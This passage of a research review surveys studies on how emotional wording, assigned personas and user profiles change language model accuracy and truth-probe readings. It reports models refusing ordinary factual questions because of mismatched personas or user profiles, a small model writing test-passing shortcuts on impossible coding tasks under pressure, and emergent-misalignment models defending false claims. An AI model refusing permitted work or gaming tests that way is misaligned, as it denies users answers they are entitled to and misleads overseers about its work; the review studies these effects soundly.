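Emotion also affected ordinary models in EMOFACT, most of all on open-ended medical questions, where emotional sentences cut the original Llama's accuracy from 43% to 29%. The same model improved by four points on multiple-choice medical questions. This contrast fits the idea that emotion does more harm when the model has to write a reply.

Llama's accuracy was 42% when the emotional sentence came before the medical question, almost the same as without it, but fell to 17% when the sentence came last. In some of these cases, the model directed the user to crisis support and never answered the question. These replies are scored as wrong, although they contain no false medical claim. Mentioning crisis support is reasonable when a user writes about drowning in despair, but the model should also have answered the medical question. The result is therefore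 best described as a failure to use knowledge rather than a shift toward a falsehood.

Emotional sentences did help, however, on a test that asks models to argue for falsehoods, such as a faked moon landing. All six model versions scored 5 to 24 points higher for honesty. A model that responds to the user's emotional state may be less likely to carry out the rest of the request. That helps prevent disinformation, but it is a problem when the user wants a diagnosis.

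### Rewriting problems in emotional language

A user can also express emotion through the wording of a question. In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) rewrote 900 problems to express anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise while keeping every number and relationship. The problems came from GSM8K and MultiArith, two sets of arithmetic word problems, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

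In one problem, Elvis drives west for 5 hours and then east for 8, at 18 miles per hour, and the model must work out how far he is from home. The answer is 3 × 18, or 54 miles. In the version reworded to express disgust, Elvis has to "slobber his way back east for another revolting 8 hours". Qwen-2.5-3B solved the original and two unemotional rewordings, but for the disgusted version it gave 234 miles, the total distance driven.

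Emotional rewriting typically lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 points across 18 models. On GSM8K, the average accuracy of twelve open models fell from 78.6% to 73.5%, and that of six frontier models fell from 96.5% to 94.2%. GPT-5.4, the newest of them, lost only 1.2 points. Disgust reduced accuracy the most and joy the least.

These are mostly reasoning failures, since an arithmetic problem includes the facts needed to solve it. The science questions come closer to testing stored knowledge, and the open models lost slightly more on them, 6.2 points on average.

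To check that emotion caused the errors, the researchers used text neutralisation, which rewrites an emotional message in a neutral tone. Their neutraliser was given only the emotional version, so it could not copy the original. Models then solved 70% of the problems they had got right in the original version but wrong in the emotional one. That figure probably overstates the benefit of neutralisation, because almost any rewording would turn some wrong answers back into right ones. Average accuracy is a fairer measure. On GSM8K, neutralisation recovered about three-quarters of the accuracy the open models had lost, but only a third of the frontier models' loss and none of GPT-5.4's. On the other two tests, it recovered about four-fifths of the frontier models' loss.

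Other controls also point to emotion as the cause. Unemotional paraphrases of similar length and archaic or bureaucratic versions caused no consistent change. Rewrites with disgusting details but no emotion words lowered scores by about 3.5 points, which suggests that vivid content distracts the model from the problem. Consistent with this, a judge model attributed 30% of failures on emotional versions to distraction from key details, compared with 14% on paraphrases. Misread constraints were the most common error overall, but they were just as common after neutral rewriting, so emotion does not explain them.

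### Why other studies find almost no effect

In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a short emotional sentence, such as "I feel like crying over this mess", before otherwise unchanged questions. Across three models and six benchmarks, accuracy usually stayed close to its original level. On medical questions, changing "I am sad" to "I am extremely sad" made little further difference. Sentences written by people had much the same effect as those written by GPT-4o, although that comparison used only 219 questions and one model.

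Their results on GSM8K help explain the disagreement with *TEMPER*. For four models, they compared adding a separate emotional sentence with rewording the question itself for each emotion. Averaged over models and emotions, the separate sentence reduced accuracy by about 0.2 points and the rewording by about 3.4. Llama-3.3-70B, which both studies tested, lost 3.5 points to rewording here and 3.1 in *TEMPER*, so the studies agree quite closely when both reword the question. A model can easily ignore one emotional sentence at the start, but not emotion that runs through the description of the problem.

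Rewording may also introduce errors. Surprise was by far the most harmful emotion in Zhao and colleagues' reworded questions, lowering scores by about 7 points, but it was among the least harmful in Dokme and colleagues' *TEMPER*. Dokme and colleagues checked that their rewrites preserved the mathematics, so some of the drop Zhao and colleagues found may come from rewording that changed the problems.

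The task also matters. Zhao and colleagues saw the widest variation on questions about social situations, where a feeling could be relevant to the answer, but no emotion consistently helped or harmed performance. Their benchmarks required short, checkable answers and mostly didn't include a false belief for the model to correct. The effects were near zero under these conditions but could be larger when a sad user asks for advice or states something false. Testing single messages also can't show whether emotional disclosures contribute to persona drift over a long conversation.

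Joshi, Sharma and colleagues, in *Sticks and Stones*, took more care over statistical power, which is a study's chance of detecting an effect that exists. They fixed four hypotheses in advance and ran 28,000 trials on five frontier models from 2026, giving each model the same reasoning questions with positive, negative and neutral framings. Positive framings should do more harm than negative ones if praise makes models sycophantic, while negative framings such as threats should do more harm if models reason badly under stress.

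The effects of the two framings differed by 0.04 points, and the 95% confidence interval (−0.34 to +0.42) rules out all but a very small difference. Both framings scored 1.3 to 1.4 points below neutral, but this loss was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses. The study had only 4,000 neutral trials, so the sampling error on this comparison is about 0.6 points, and the test could only just detect a loss as small as the one observed. The result is therefore not strong evidence that emotion has no effect, and it is compatible with the losses of 1 to 3 points that Dokme and colleagues found in frontier models.

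Results from a distractor with no emotional content suggest that irrelevant text of any kind may cause the loss. Joshi and colleagues added this control after seeing the main result, so it is exploratory.

The study also casts doubt on an older claim that emotional encouragement makes models more accurate. The original EmotionPrompt work reported improvements of 8% to 115%, but it estimated them from only 13 to 20 items. Results from smaller studies still conflict. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (Patel and Liang, 2026) found that positive wording made answers more accurate but also more sycophantic, while *Emotional Framing as a Control Channel* found that neutral prompts were generally the most reliable.

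A passing expression of feeling probably lowers strong models' scores on well-defined questions by a point or two at most. Weaker models' scores drop more, particularly when the emotion is part of the problem's wording.

### Neutralising a message before answering it

Telling a model to ignore emotional language seems like the simplest remedy, but it worked badly in *TEMPER*. Of eight models, the instruction helped two, made no difference to one and increased the loss in five. On the same models, neutralising the text recovered between 44% and 125% of the loss. (A figure above 100% means that the model did better on the neutralised text than on the original.)

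In about 2% of cases, the neutraliser changed the meaning, for example by dropping a quantity or altering what was being asked. For GPT-5.4, which lost little to begin with, such errors could cancel the benefit. A neutraliser also removes information that a good reply may need. On the EMOFACT medical questions, a model given only neutral text would be more likely to answer but would have no cue to mention crisis support. Neutralisation therefore suits homework problems better than conversations with people in distress.

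### Pressure and impossible coding tasks

Emotional pressure can also affect whether a model admits that it can't do something. In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) gave Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a very small model, four coding tasks with impossible constraints. One was to find the exact sum of any list in a fixed amount of time, however long the list, without loops or the built-in sum function. After a first attempt, the model received one of eight follow-up messages, and Usman tested each message 20 times.

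| Follow-up message | Runs that acknowledged the problem | Runs with signs of a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 7 | 0 |
| Curiosity | 6 | 0 |
| Encouragement | 4 | 0 |
| Urgency | 3 | 3 |
| Shame | 2 | 0 |
| Threat | 2 | 2 |
| An audience to impress | 0 | 0 |
| "Pressure" | 0 | 11 |

In a separate run with a 2-billion-parameter model, acknowledgments fell from 15 of 20 under the calm message to 2 of 20 under pressure.

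The pressure message told the model that only the visible tests mattered and that "a narrow shortcut is acceptable", so a model that took a shortcut was doing what the user allowed. The shortcuts therefore don't show that stress made the models forget that the task was impossible. Shame, urgency and an audience, which put pressure on the model without giving permission, led to signs of a shortcut in only 3 of 60 runs. Permission to skip verification similarly made models accept more false premises.

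The calm message is not neutral either, because it tells the model that no honest general solution exists. The seven acknowledgments may only repeat what the user said, so they don't show that the model knew the task was impossible, or that pressure stopped it from using that knowledge.

The scoring makes this problem worse. Usman counted acknowledgments and shortcuts by searching for phrases such as "general case" and "visible tests". The first appears in the calm message and the second in the pressure message, so a model that echoed the user would score as honest in one condition and as cheating in the other. A stricter measure counts programs that pass all the visible tests but fail some hidden ones. By that measure, there were three shortcuts in 20 runs under pressure, one with an audience and none under the other messages.

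The experiment supports the idea that a message can make a model stop checking, or stop reporting what it finds, more than the idea that emotion blocks access to a fact. Usman also compared the model's activations under each message with those under the calm one. Urgency shifted them most and pressure least, although pressure produced by far the most signs of a shortcut. Dokme and colleagues found that emotional rewriting moved a model's final-layer activations three to four times as far from the original as neutral rewriting did. Such a shift shows that emotion affects the network's activations, but its size doesn't reliably predict how much the answer will change.

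## Personas assigned to the model or disclosed by the user

A developer or user can assign the model a persona with a prompt such as "You are a world-class expert in physics". Users can also describe themselves, and some assistants store these details and add them to later prompts. Neither kind of description changes the facts, so a factual question, such as who invented the hovercraft, should normally get the same answer with or without it. The main exception is an assigned role that calls for a worse answer.

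### Expert personas

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all suggested that developers use expert personas. The hope is that a model told to be an expert will answer in ways associated with correct answers. In *Playing Pretend*, a Wharton School report, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested expert personas on six models from OpenAI and Google. They asked 198 PhD-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark and 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, each 25 times per prompt.

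On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona reliably helped any model. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert persona, and there were nine significant losses. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash. Five expert personas raised its accuracy, the engineering expert by about nine points, but none significantly helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the gains may be specific to one model. Accuracy on individual questions also changed greatly in both directions, which these averages don't show.

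Matching the expert to the subject did not help on GPQA Diamond either, and a mismatch harmed one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. With a persona from an unrelated field, it refused to answer in 10.56 of the 25 trials on average, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. If refusals count as errors, its accuracy could not have exceeded 58%. The refusals were partly obedience to the persona, since a human economist might also decline a physics question. But the prompt described the model only as an expert in one field, not as ignorant of the others.

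Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that personas lowered a model's accuracy on MMLU. Accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a label of about five tokens, such as "You are a mathematician", and 66.3% with a description of about 150 tokens. Refusals cannot explain the drop. The researchers scored the model by comparing the probabilities it gave to the four answer letters, so it had no opportunity to refuse.

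They suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode at the expense of recalling facts. The model learns facts in pretraining, and post-training teaches it to adopt a tone, keep to a format and refuse harmful requests. A persona prompt should therefore help with the abilities learned in post-training and interfere with recalling facts. Some of their results fit this explanation. A persona describing a safety monitor raised one model's refusal rate for jailbreak attempts from 53.2% to 70.9%. On MT-Bench, a conversational test scored from 1 to 10, long expert personas raised the score for extracting information by 0.65 and lowered the score for coding by 0.65.

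However, scores for science and reasoning also rose, although both surely depend on pretraining, and each MT-Bench category has only ten questions. The researchers did not look inside the models for a change of mode. On social science questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is worse than guessing. The researchers had no social science expert persona, so they used a description of a highly capable, helpful assistant. Nothing in that description should make a model forget social science, and it lowered accuracy on MMLU's miscellaneous subjects only from 74.2% to 68.0%. The prompt probably disrupted how the model chose an answer letter, not its knowledge of the subject.

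In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) report more favourable results for expert personas. They tested nine open models on 27 tasks, and the persona helped or made no significant difference in 78–100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Differences in method could explain the two teams' disagreement. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used one-line personas, included models with over 70 billion parameters, and took the answer from a written response.

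In one study, the most successful personas were specific to each question, such as an expert in Minoan civilisation. Another model wrote these personas after reading the question, so some of the benefit may have come from their hinting at its topic.

### Using a persona only where it helps

Hu and colleagues' remedy, which they call PRISM, is to let the model decide when to answer in an expert's manner. The training has several steps:

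- The model writes questions suited to each of 12 personas, then answers each question with and without the persona.
- It compares the two answers twice, in opposite orders. The persona's answer wins only if the model prefers it both times.
- The researchers train a small add-on to the weights to reproduce the winning answers without a persona prompt.
- They train a gate to predict, from the question alone, whether the persona's answer would win.

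The gate is a simple classifier:

gate score = σ(W × h)

Here h is the residual-stream vector at the last position after the first layer, W is a set of trained weights, and σ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. If the score is at least 0.5, the add-on switches on. Otherwise, the original model answers.

With PRISM, Qwen2.5-7B's MT-Bench score rose from 7.56 to 7.76, and its MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%. The gate activated the add-on for only about 6% of MMLU questions, so accuracy stayed the same mostly because the model answered the rest without it. PRISM avoids the damage from personas but does not repair it. Because the model judges its own answers, an answer could win by sounding more expert without being more accurate. The team tested PRISM only on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

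### Personas that imply ignorance

Basil and colleagues also told models to be a layperson with no special training, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, or a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese. All three personas lowered o4-mini's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, and the four-year-old persona lowered GPT-4o's. The models may simply have been following instructions, since playing a four-year-old convincingly means getting questions about quantum mechanics wrong. Playing a layperson also means getting most of the questions wrong, since skilled non-experts score only 34% on them, even with unrestricted access to the web.

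Researchers disagree about whether such losses are a fault. Basil and colleagues describe them as harm to performance. Luz de Araujo and colleagues count them as fidelity to the persona, since a model told it has little education should do worse than one told it has a degree. The models they tested were not very faithful by that standard. Each step up in education, from uneducated through school and college to graduate level, raised accuracy by an average of 0.7 points, or 3.5 points over all five steps. That is far less than the gap one would expect between an uneducated person and a graduate on questions like these.

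However, the young-child persona raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on GPQA Diamond by almost ten points. Obedience to the persona cannot explain this, but the increase could be due to chance, given the many combinations of model and persona tested.

An accuracy score cannot show whether a model is playing ignorant or has lost access to the answer. Telling the two apart would require evidence beyond what the model says in the role, such as its internal representation of truth.

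### Characters who should not know the answer

Historical characters make the problem easier, because their date of death sets a fairly clear limit on what they should know. In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models play 100 people who died between 1890 and 1993. They asked the models who was US president in years up to three decades before and after each death, and to name presidents by number. Without a role, the models answered every question correctly.

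A single accuracy score would count "I don't know" as an error, even when the role requires it. The researchers therefore used three measures:

- The abstention rate is the share of responses in which the model refuses or says that the character could not know.
- The answer rate is the share in which it gives an answer, whether or not it also abstains.
- Conditional accuracy is the share of correct answers among responses without an abstention.

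Suppose a model playing Marilyn Monroe, who died in 1962, gets 100 questions about later presidents. It abstains on 20 of them but then answers 12 of those. It answers the other 80 directly and gets 74 right. Its abstention rate is 20%, its answer rate is (80 + 12)/100, or 92%, and its conditional accuracy is 74/80, or 92.5%.

Results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar. On questions about events after the character's death, it abstained 18.7% of the time and gave an answer 93.8% of the time. In one response, the model played a Marie Curie who did not know who the 46th president was, so she asked her husband, who told her it was Joe Biden. This is partly because the model sometimes loses track of the character's death. In role, it correctly answered whether the character was dead or alive 88.9% of the time, compared with 100% when asked about the same people out of role.

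Conditional accuracy fell from 100% to 92% in Llama and by about as much in Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4.1 nano, but hardly at all in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These errors are better evidence of suppression than the abstentions. A model playing a dead character might reasonably name the last president of that character's lifetime, but this doesn't explain why accuracy also fell when the models played living public figures.

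The team then tried a stricter prompt that stated the year of death and told the model to compare dates, abstain on later events and answer correctly on earlier ones. Llama's abstention rate after death rose by 75.5 points, bringing it much closer to what the role requires, but its conditional accuracy fell by a further 6.5 points. Following instructions can't explain the extra errors, because the prompt asked for correct answers.

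On another test, which asked whether a given artwork came out in a given year, Llama's conditional accuracy fell from 85.0% to 38.6%. Guessing at yes-or-no questions would give 50%, so the role must have pushed the model toward one of the answers. If many of the works appeared after the character died, the model might have answered "no" in character, meaning that no such work existed. Some of these errors would then also come from the model obeying the instruction to play the role.

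### Profiles of the user

A description of the user doesn't give the model a role to play, so following instructions is much less likely to explain a wrong answer. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed a one-sentence user profile before factual questions from five benchmarks. Some profiles described a person likely to ask the question. Others were drawn at random from a large public collection, so an aspiring shipbroker might ask about medicine. The following accuracies are for PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions answered yes, no or maybe.

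| Model | No profile | Matching profile | Random profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 40.2% | 47.6% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.0% | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 53.2% | 55.0% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | 48.0% | 46.3% | 39.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.4% | 50.8% | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.1% | 47.8% | 41.8% |

Claude Sonnet 3 lost 22 points, or 55% of its original accuracy. Its score with a random profile is well below the 33% expected from guessing, which suggests that it was declining to answer or hedging. The other models lost between 3 and 9 points. On TriviaQA, Sonnet 3 scored about 28 points lower with a random profile, while the other five models' scores barely changed.

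These tests already included a system prompt telling the model to be an objective question-answering assistant. Without that prompt, a random profile changed Sonnet 3.5's accuracy on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, by 22% in relative terms, compared with 0.3% with the prompt.

The team examined 2,000 cases in which a random profile changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them, the model claimed not to know the answer, and in 565 it remarked that the question did not fit the user. It refused 206 questions as irrelevant to the user and 65 on ethical grounds. Some responses could fall into more than one category. When a user described as a skilled safecracker asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli, the model refused to help with breaking into safes. It had answered "Greece" without a profile.

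These are clearer cases of suppression than most because the profile contains no evidence against the answer. But the accuracies in the table are net figures, not suppression rates.

The benefit of a matching profile may be partly an artefact, because the model under test wrote these profiles from the questions and some contain clues to the answer. For a question about where Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine, one profile described a student of chronobiology research in German universities.

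Profiles can also affect answers by suggesting how much the user will understand. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) added short biographies to questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of questions from less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with 3.61% with no biography. In one refusal, it wrote that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". The model answered some of the same questions correctly for other users, so it had the knowledge to answer them.

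That model is long out of date, but *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that irrelevant profiles still lowered accuracy on arithmetic, common-sense and MMLU questions by up to 4.3%. OpenAI's models were comparatively robust, while Gemini models more often worked the profile into their answers.

### Framing that releases a withheld answer

A change of framing can also draw out an answer that a model would otherwise withhold. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) put 864 survey questions about values and opinions to 26 models. They compared the answers with survey results from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Accuracy here means agreement with the people surveyed, whatever one thinks of their opinions:

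agreement = 1 − |model's answer − survey average| / width of the scale

If a country's average on a scale from 1 to 4 is 3.4 and the model answers 2.5, the agreement is 1 − 0.9/3, or 0.7.

Post-trained models refused 23.9% of the 29 most sensitive questions, on subjects such as homosexuality and domestic violence, but only 12.4% of harmless ones. When a model refused, the researchers inferred its answer from the probabilities it gave to the points on the scale at the start of its reply. On the sensitive questions, these inferred answers had an average agreement of 0.718, compared with 0.690 for answers given freely. Zahraei and colleagues call this the alignment veto. They think safety training stops the model from expressing an accurate answer it has already formed.

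The difference of 0.028 is small and comes from comparing different questions. Models may refuse most often on subjects where public opinion is lopsided and therefore easy to predict.

Changing the framing gives stronger evidence. The researchers asked some questions without mentioning a nationality, some after telling the model to imagine being a person of a given nationality, and some about how an average person of that nationality would respond. On sensitive questions, asking about an average person lowered refusals and improved agreement, by 2.6 times as much as asking the model to be that person. Models that tended to refuse gained the most, and base models, which have had no safety training, gained almost nothing. If the framing only made the question easier to answer, base models should have gained too.

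However, the framing changes the question. How an average Jordanian would answer is a factual matter, whereas the neutral version seems to ask for the model's own opinion, which it may have good reason not to give. Refusing the neutral version is therefore not necessarily a fault, but a refusal is poor evidence that the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

The method also has limits. Zahraei and colleagues classify 11 of the 29 sensitive questions as cases of withheld knowledge. On another nine, mostly about gender equality, the models answered readily but inaccurately, so there was no withheld answer to recover. Asking about an average person brought the models' answers closer to each country's average but made the models worse at reproducing the range of opinion within the country.

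### What decides the direction of the effect

A persona's relevance to the task matters most when a mismatch gives the model a reason to refuse, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3. Otherwise its effect is small. In the regressions by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, moving from an unrelated expert persona to a related one and from a related one to an exact match each added only 0.2 points.

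Even details irrelevant to the task can lower accuracy. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave models one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours, and accuracy sometimes fell by almost 30 points. They judged each model by its worst name or colour, which exaggerates the problem. Even if none of the twelve names had any effect, the worst could look significantly harmful in about a quarter of tasks by chance. But average accuracy across the names and colours also fell, so the effect is probably real. Telling models to ignore irrelevant details helped only the largest ones.

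Longer persona descriptions seem to strengthen a persona's effect, whether helpful or harmful. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the long personas lowered MMLU scores the most, but the long safety-monitor description also raised refusals of jailbreak attempts about twice as much as the short one. Longer descriptions also contain more instructions, so length may not be the cause. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) found a similar pattern with user profiles, where adding more of a user's history to the prompt lowered scores on factual questions.

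Personas that imply ignorance usually lower accuracy when they describe the model, but their effects are less consistent when they describe the user. Claude Sonnet 3 scored 40.8% on PubMedQA for advanced readers and 31.0% for beginners, but it did better for pupils preparing a science fair project (49.2%) than for senior experts (44.6%). On SimpleQA, Sonnet 3.5's accuracy fell from 31.5% to 14.5% when the user seemed credulous and to 16.0% when the user seemed sceptical. Simplifying answers for less capable users would not explain such a large drop with sceptical users.

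The same persona can also help one model and harm another. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) found that all ten personas tested raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on questions about Igbo culture by 8 to 13 points, while personas lowered the accuracy of the larger Llama-3.3-70B. Every persona helped the smaller model, so the gain can't have come from the expertise that any one persona implied. Perhaps having any persona made the model answer more carefully.

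The type of task may explain why expert personas remain popular despite their poor record on factual tests. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions, and another model scored its answers from 1 to 5. Choosing a suitable expert persona for each question raised the depth score from 3.64 to 3.92, but lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55 and barely changed accuracy. Overall, expert personas did slightly better on requests for advice, while the plain prompt did better on requests for an explanation.

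Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, found the same gain in depth in seven of eight models on tasks from real conversations. The score of the eighth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, hardly changed. With personas, the models also tended to add more statistics, institutions and citations that the prompt did not support, mainly because their answers were longer. The researchers did not check whether these details were false. The personas did more harm to how well the models followed explicit instructions, such as to include certain words or avoid commas. In every model, the share of responses that obeyed all such instructions fell by between 17 and 30 percentage points, and the length of the answers did not explain the drop.

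## Whether role-play changes what the model represents as true

When a model in character gives a wrong answer, it may only be acting, or the role may have changed what the network represents as true. Researchers have tried to find out which by applying truth probes to models during role-play, but two of the main studies seem to contradict each other. Sturgeon and colleagues found that role-play barely changes how a model represents false claims. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, 2026) found that a few turns of conversation can make a probe mark false answers as true and true ones as false.

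### Claims that a historical character would accept

Sturgeon and colleagues chose historical characters because their beliefs are fairly well known, whereas nobody can say what Voldemort thinks about most subjects. Their 15 main personas were ten real people, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five typical figures, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, another model wrote 120 statements of each kind. These are examples for Darwin:

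| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light (era-believed) | The Sun orbits the Earth (era-false) |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection (era-true) | The continents drift across the Earth (era-disbelieved) |

The main comparison is between era-believed and era-false claims. Both are false today, so a probe that tracks only truth should score them alike. If playing Darwin changes what the model represents as true, the probe's score should move toward true for the claim about the aether but not for the claim about the Sun.

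The team put the models into character in four ways:

- A system prompt described the character's identity, era, manner and limits of knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers gave facts about the character's life without naming the character.
- Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers in the character's voice.
- Open Character Training started from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. It trained the model to prefer replies that fitted the description, then to describe itself in character.

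With the first and third methods, Llama 3.3 70B answered in character on at least 98% of questions about its identity. With 32 biographical facts, it did so only half the time.

To compare models, the researchers put the probe's scores on a common scale:

calibrated score = (score − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

Claims are scored on a calibrated scale where a typical false statement scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1. In Llama, persona fine-tuning raised the score of era-believed claims by only 0.05, to 0.43, while era-true claims scored 0.86.

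These figures imply that era-believed claims scored about 0.38 before any role-play, well above ordinary falsehoods. The aether was a serious theory, so a probe that responds partly to plausibility would score it higher than a random error about a city's location.

The role has a clearer effect when the two kinds of false claim are compared. In the probe's raw units, era-believed claims gained 0.86 relative to era-false ones under a system prompt and 0.93 after persona fine-tuning, and the difference was positive for all 15 personas. After fine-tuning, the difference came mainly from lower scores for era-false claims, while scores for era-believed claims hardly changed. The role therefore affects the network's activations, but it doesn't make claims about the aether score as true.

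Any extra text might produce such a difference, so the team also tried encyclopaedia facts and biographical facts about other characters. In Qwen 3 8B, only facts about the right character produced a difference in favour of era-believed claims. In Llama, all the facts did so to some extent, but those about the right character had the largest effect. The Llama comparison is less reliable because it comes from layer 30, where the probe fails on chat-formatted text.

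### Defending a claim and reasoning from it

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, proposed three ways to measure how deeply a model believes a claim: whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether the network represents the claim like a true statement. They developed these tests for false facts they had implanted, such as the claim that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model that believes this should use the higher temperature when it writes code for a smart oven.

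Sturgeon and colleagues adapted two of the tests for role-play. In the challenge test, they placed a claim believed in the character's era in the model's own reply, followed by "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another model judged whether the model's next reply defended the claim. In the generalisation test, they followed the claim with a question whose answer depended on it, and the judge checked whether the model reasoned as if the claim were true.

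After persona fine-tuning, Llama defended claims believed in its persona's era 14.2% of the time and reasoned consistently from them 34.5% of the time. When challenged about the aether, the model playing Darwin stayed in character but replied that he was not a physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty.

The persona models defended era-true claims 64.9% of the time, so neither modesty nor a general tendency to back down explains their low rate for era-believed ones. Both explanations were plausible, since the persona prompt described Darwin as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, and the challenge is the kind of pushback that makes models abandon correct answers.

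For comparison, the team tested models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Their Llama model had been trained on bad medical advice and gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions unrelated to medicine.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Lift on the truth probe | False claims defended | Consistent reasoning from false claims |
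|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The figures for emergent misalignment come from different sets of claims. The lift of 0.28 is an average over claims that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible. The 56% covers all 13 categories of claim in the test, including harmless falsehoods such as Paris being the capital of Germany. The probe's score barely changed on the harmless falsehoods, yet the model defended them at high rates too. A model can therefore defend a false claim without representing it as true.

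The lift for Open Character Training is also hard to compare with the others. Elsewhere, the paper gives the same number as how much more era-believed claims rose than era-false ones at layer 30, while the number for emergent misalignment comes from layer 56.

Emergent misalignment goes deeper than persona fine-tuning, and the amount of training does not explain the difference. Two Llama models were trained with the same settings on 7,049 examples each, one to play the mathematician Ada Lovelace and the other on bad medical advice. The Lovelace model showed a lift of 0.17 and defended 3.3% of its false claims, compared with 0.44 and 45.8% for the misaligned model.

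Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that persona fine-tuning selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment changes the model's outlook. Their evidence is that a probe retrained after persona fine-tuning pointed in almost the same direction as the original, with a cosine similarity of 0.97. After emergent misalignment, the similarity was 0.58.

Open Character Training also seems to go beyond acting, at least in Llama. The trained models denied modern truths 37.5 points more often than the original model. But the size of the internal change depends heavily on how it is measured. At layer 56, era-believed claims gained 0.20 relative to era-false ones with a retrained probe and 0.04 with the original probe. The gain was 0.39 with the original probe's direction and recalculated averages for true and false statements.

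Sturgeon and colleagues describe belief as having layers: saying something, defending it, reasoning from it, and representing it as true. The evidence doesn't fit a fixed order. The misaligned model defended harmless falsehoods without representing them as true. Slocum and colleagues found the opposite when they gave Llama 3.3 70B system prompts that argued for a false fact. The model used the false fact in related tasks, and a standard truth probe usually marked it as true and the real fact as false, yet the model often abandoned the false fact when another model argued against it.

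### Facts that reverse during a conversation

Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They added a yes-or-no question to the end of a conversation, supplied "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply, and read the residual stream at that word. They supplied each answer in turn so they could compare how the model represented the right and wrong answers, regardless of which one it would have given.

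Their probe gives each answer a score, φ, which is higher for answers that it classifies as factual. They summarised the results with a factuality margin:

margin = sum over all questions of [φ(right answer) − φ(wrong answer)]

Suppose the question is whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If "No" scores −1 and "Yes" scores 2 after the context changes, the question subtracts 3. A negative total usually means that the probe scores the wrong answer higher on most questions, although a few large reversals can outweigh many small correct differences.

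The team first told the model that it was opposite day and to give the opposite of every real answer. After this instruction and two examples, the margin on new science questions turned negative. When asked to answer for itself, the model got 11.8% of general questions right, compared with 99% without the instruction. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way.

The obvious explanation is that the probe had learned to recognise the answer the model was supposed to give, which in ordinary training data is nearly always the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, to make it find a signal that stayed the same when the instructions reversed.

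They used this new probe on two conversations that other models had taken part in or written, replayed as if Gemma had produced the replies. One was about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin for general science questions stayed positive in both conversations, but the margin for questions about the topic under discussion became negative. The model's own answers followed much the same pattern:

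| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | Accuracy after the conversation about consciousness | Accuracy after the conversation about chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The result for chakras is easier to interpret than the result for consciousness, because philosophers disagree about the answers to some of the consciousness questions. After the conversation, the model got every chakra question wrong, including those it had answered correctly before. The raw suppression rate is therefore 100%, although some of these wrong answers may have been appropriate for the role.

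The margin reversed in much the same way when the researchers repeated the user's side of the conversation about consciousness but let Gemma write its own replies instead of supplying them. In another script, two language models argued about whether they were conscious, and the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn.

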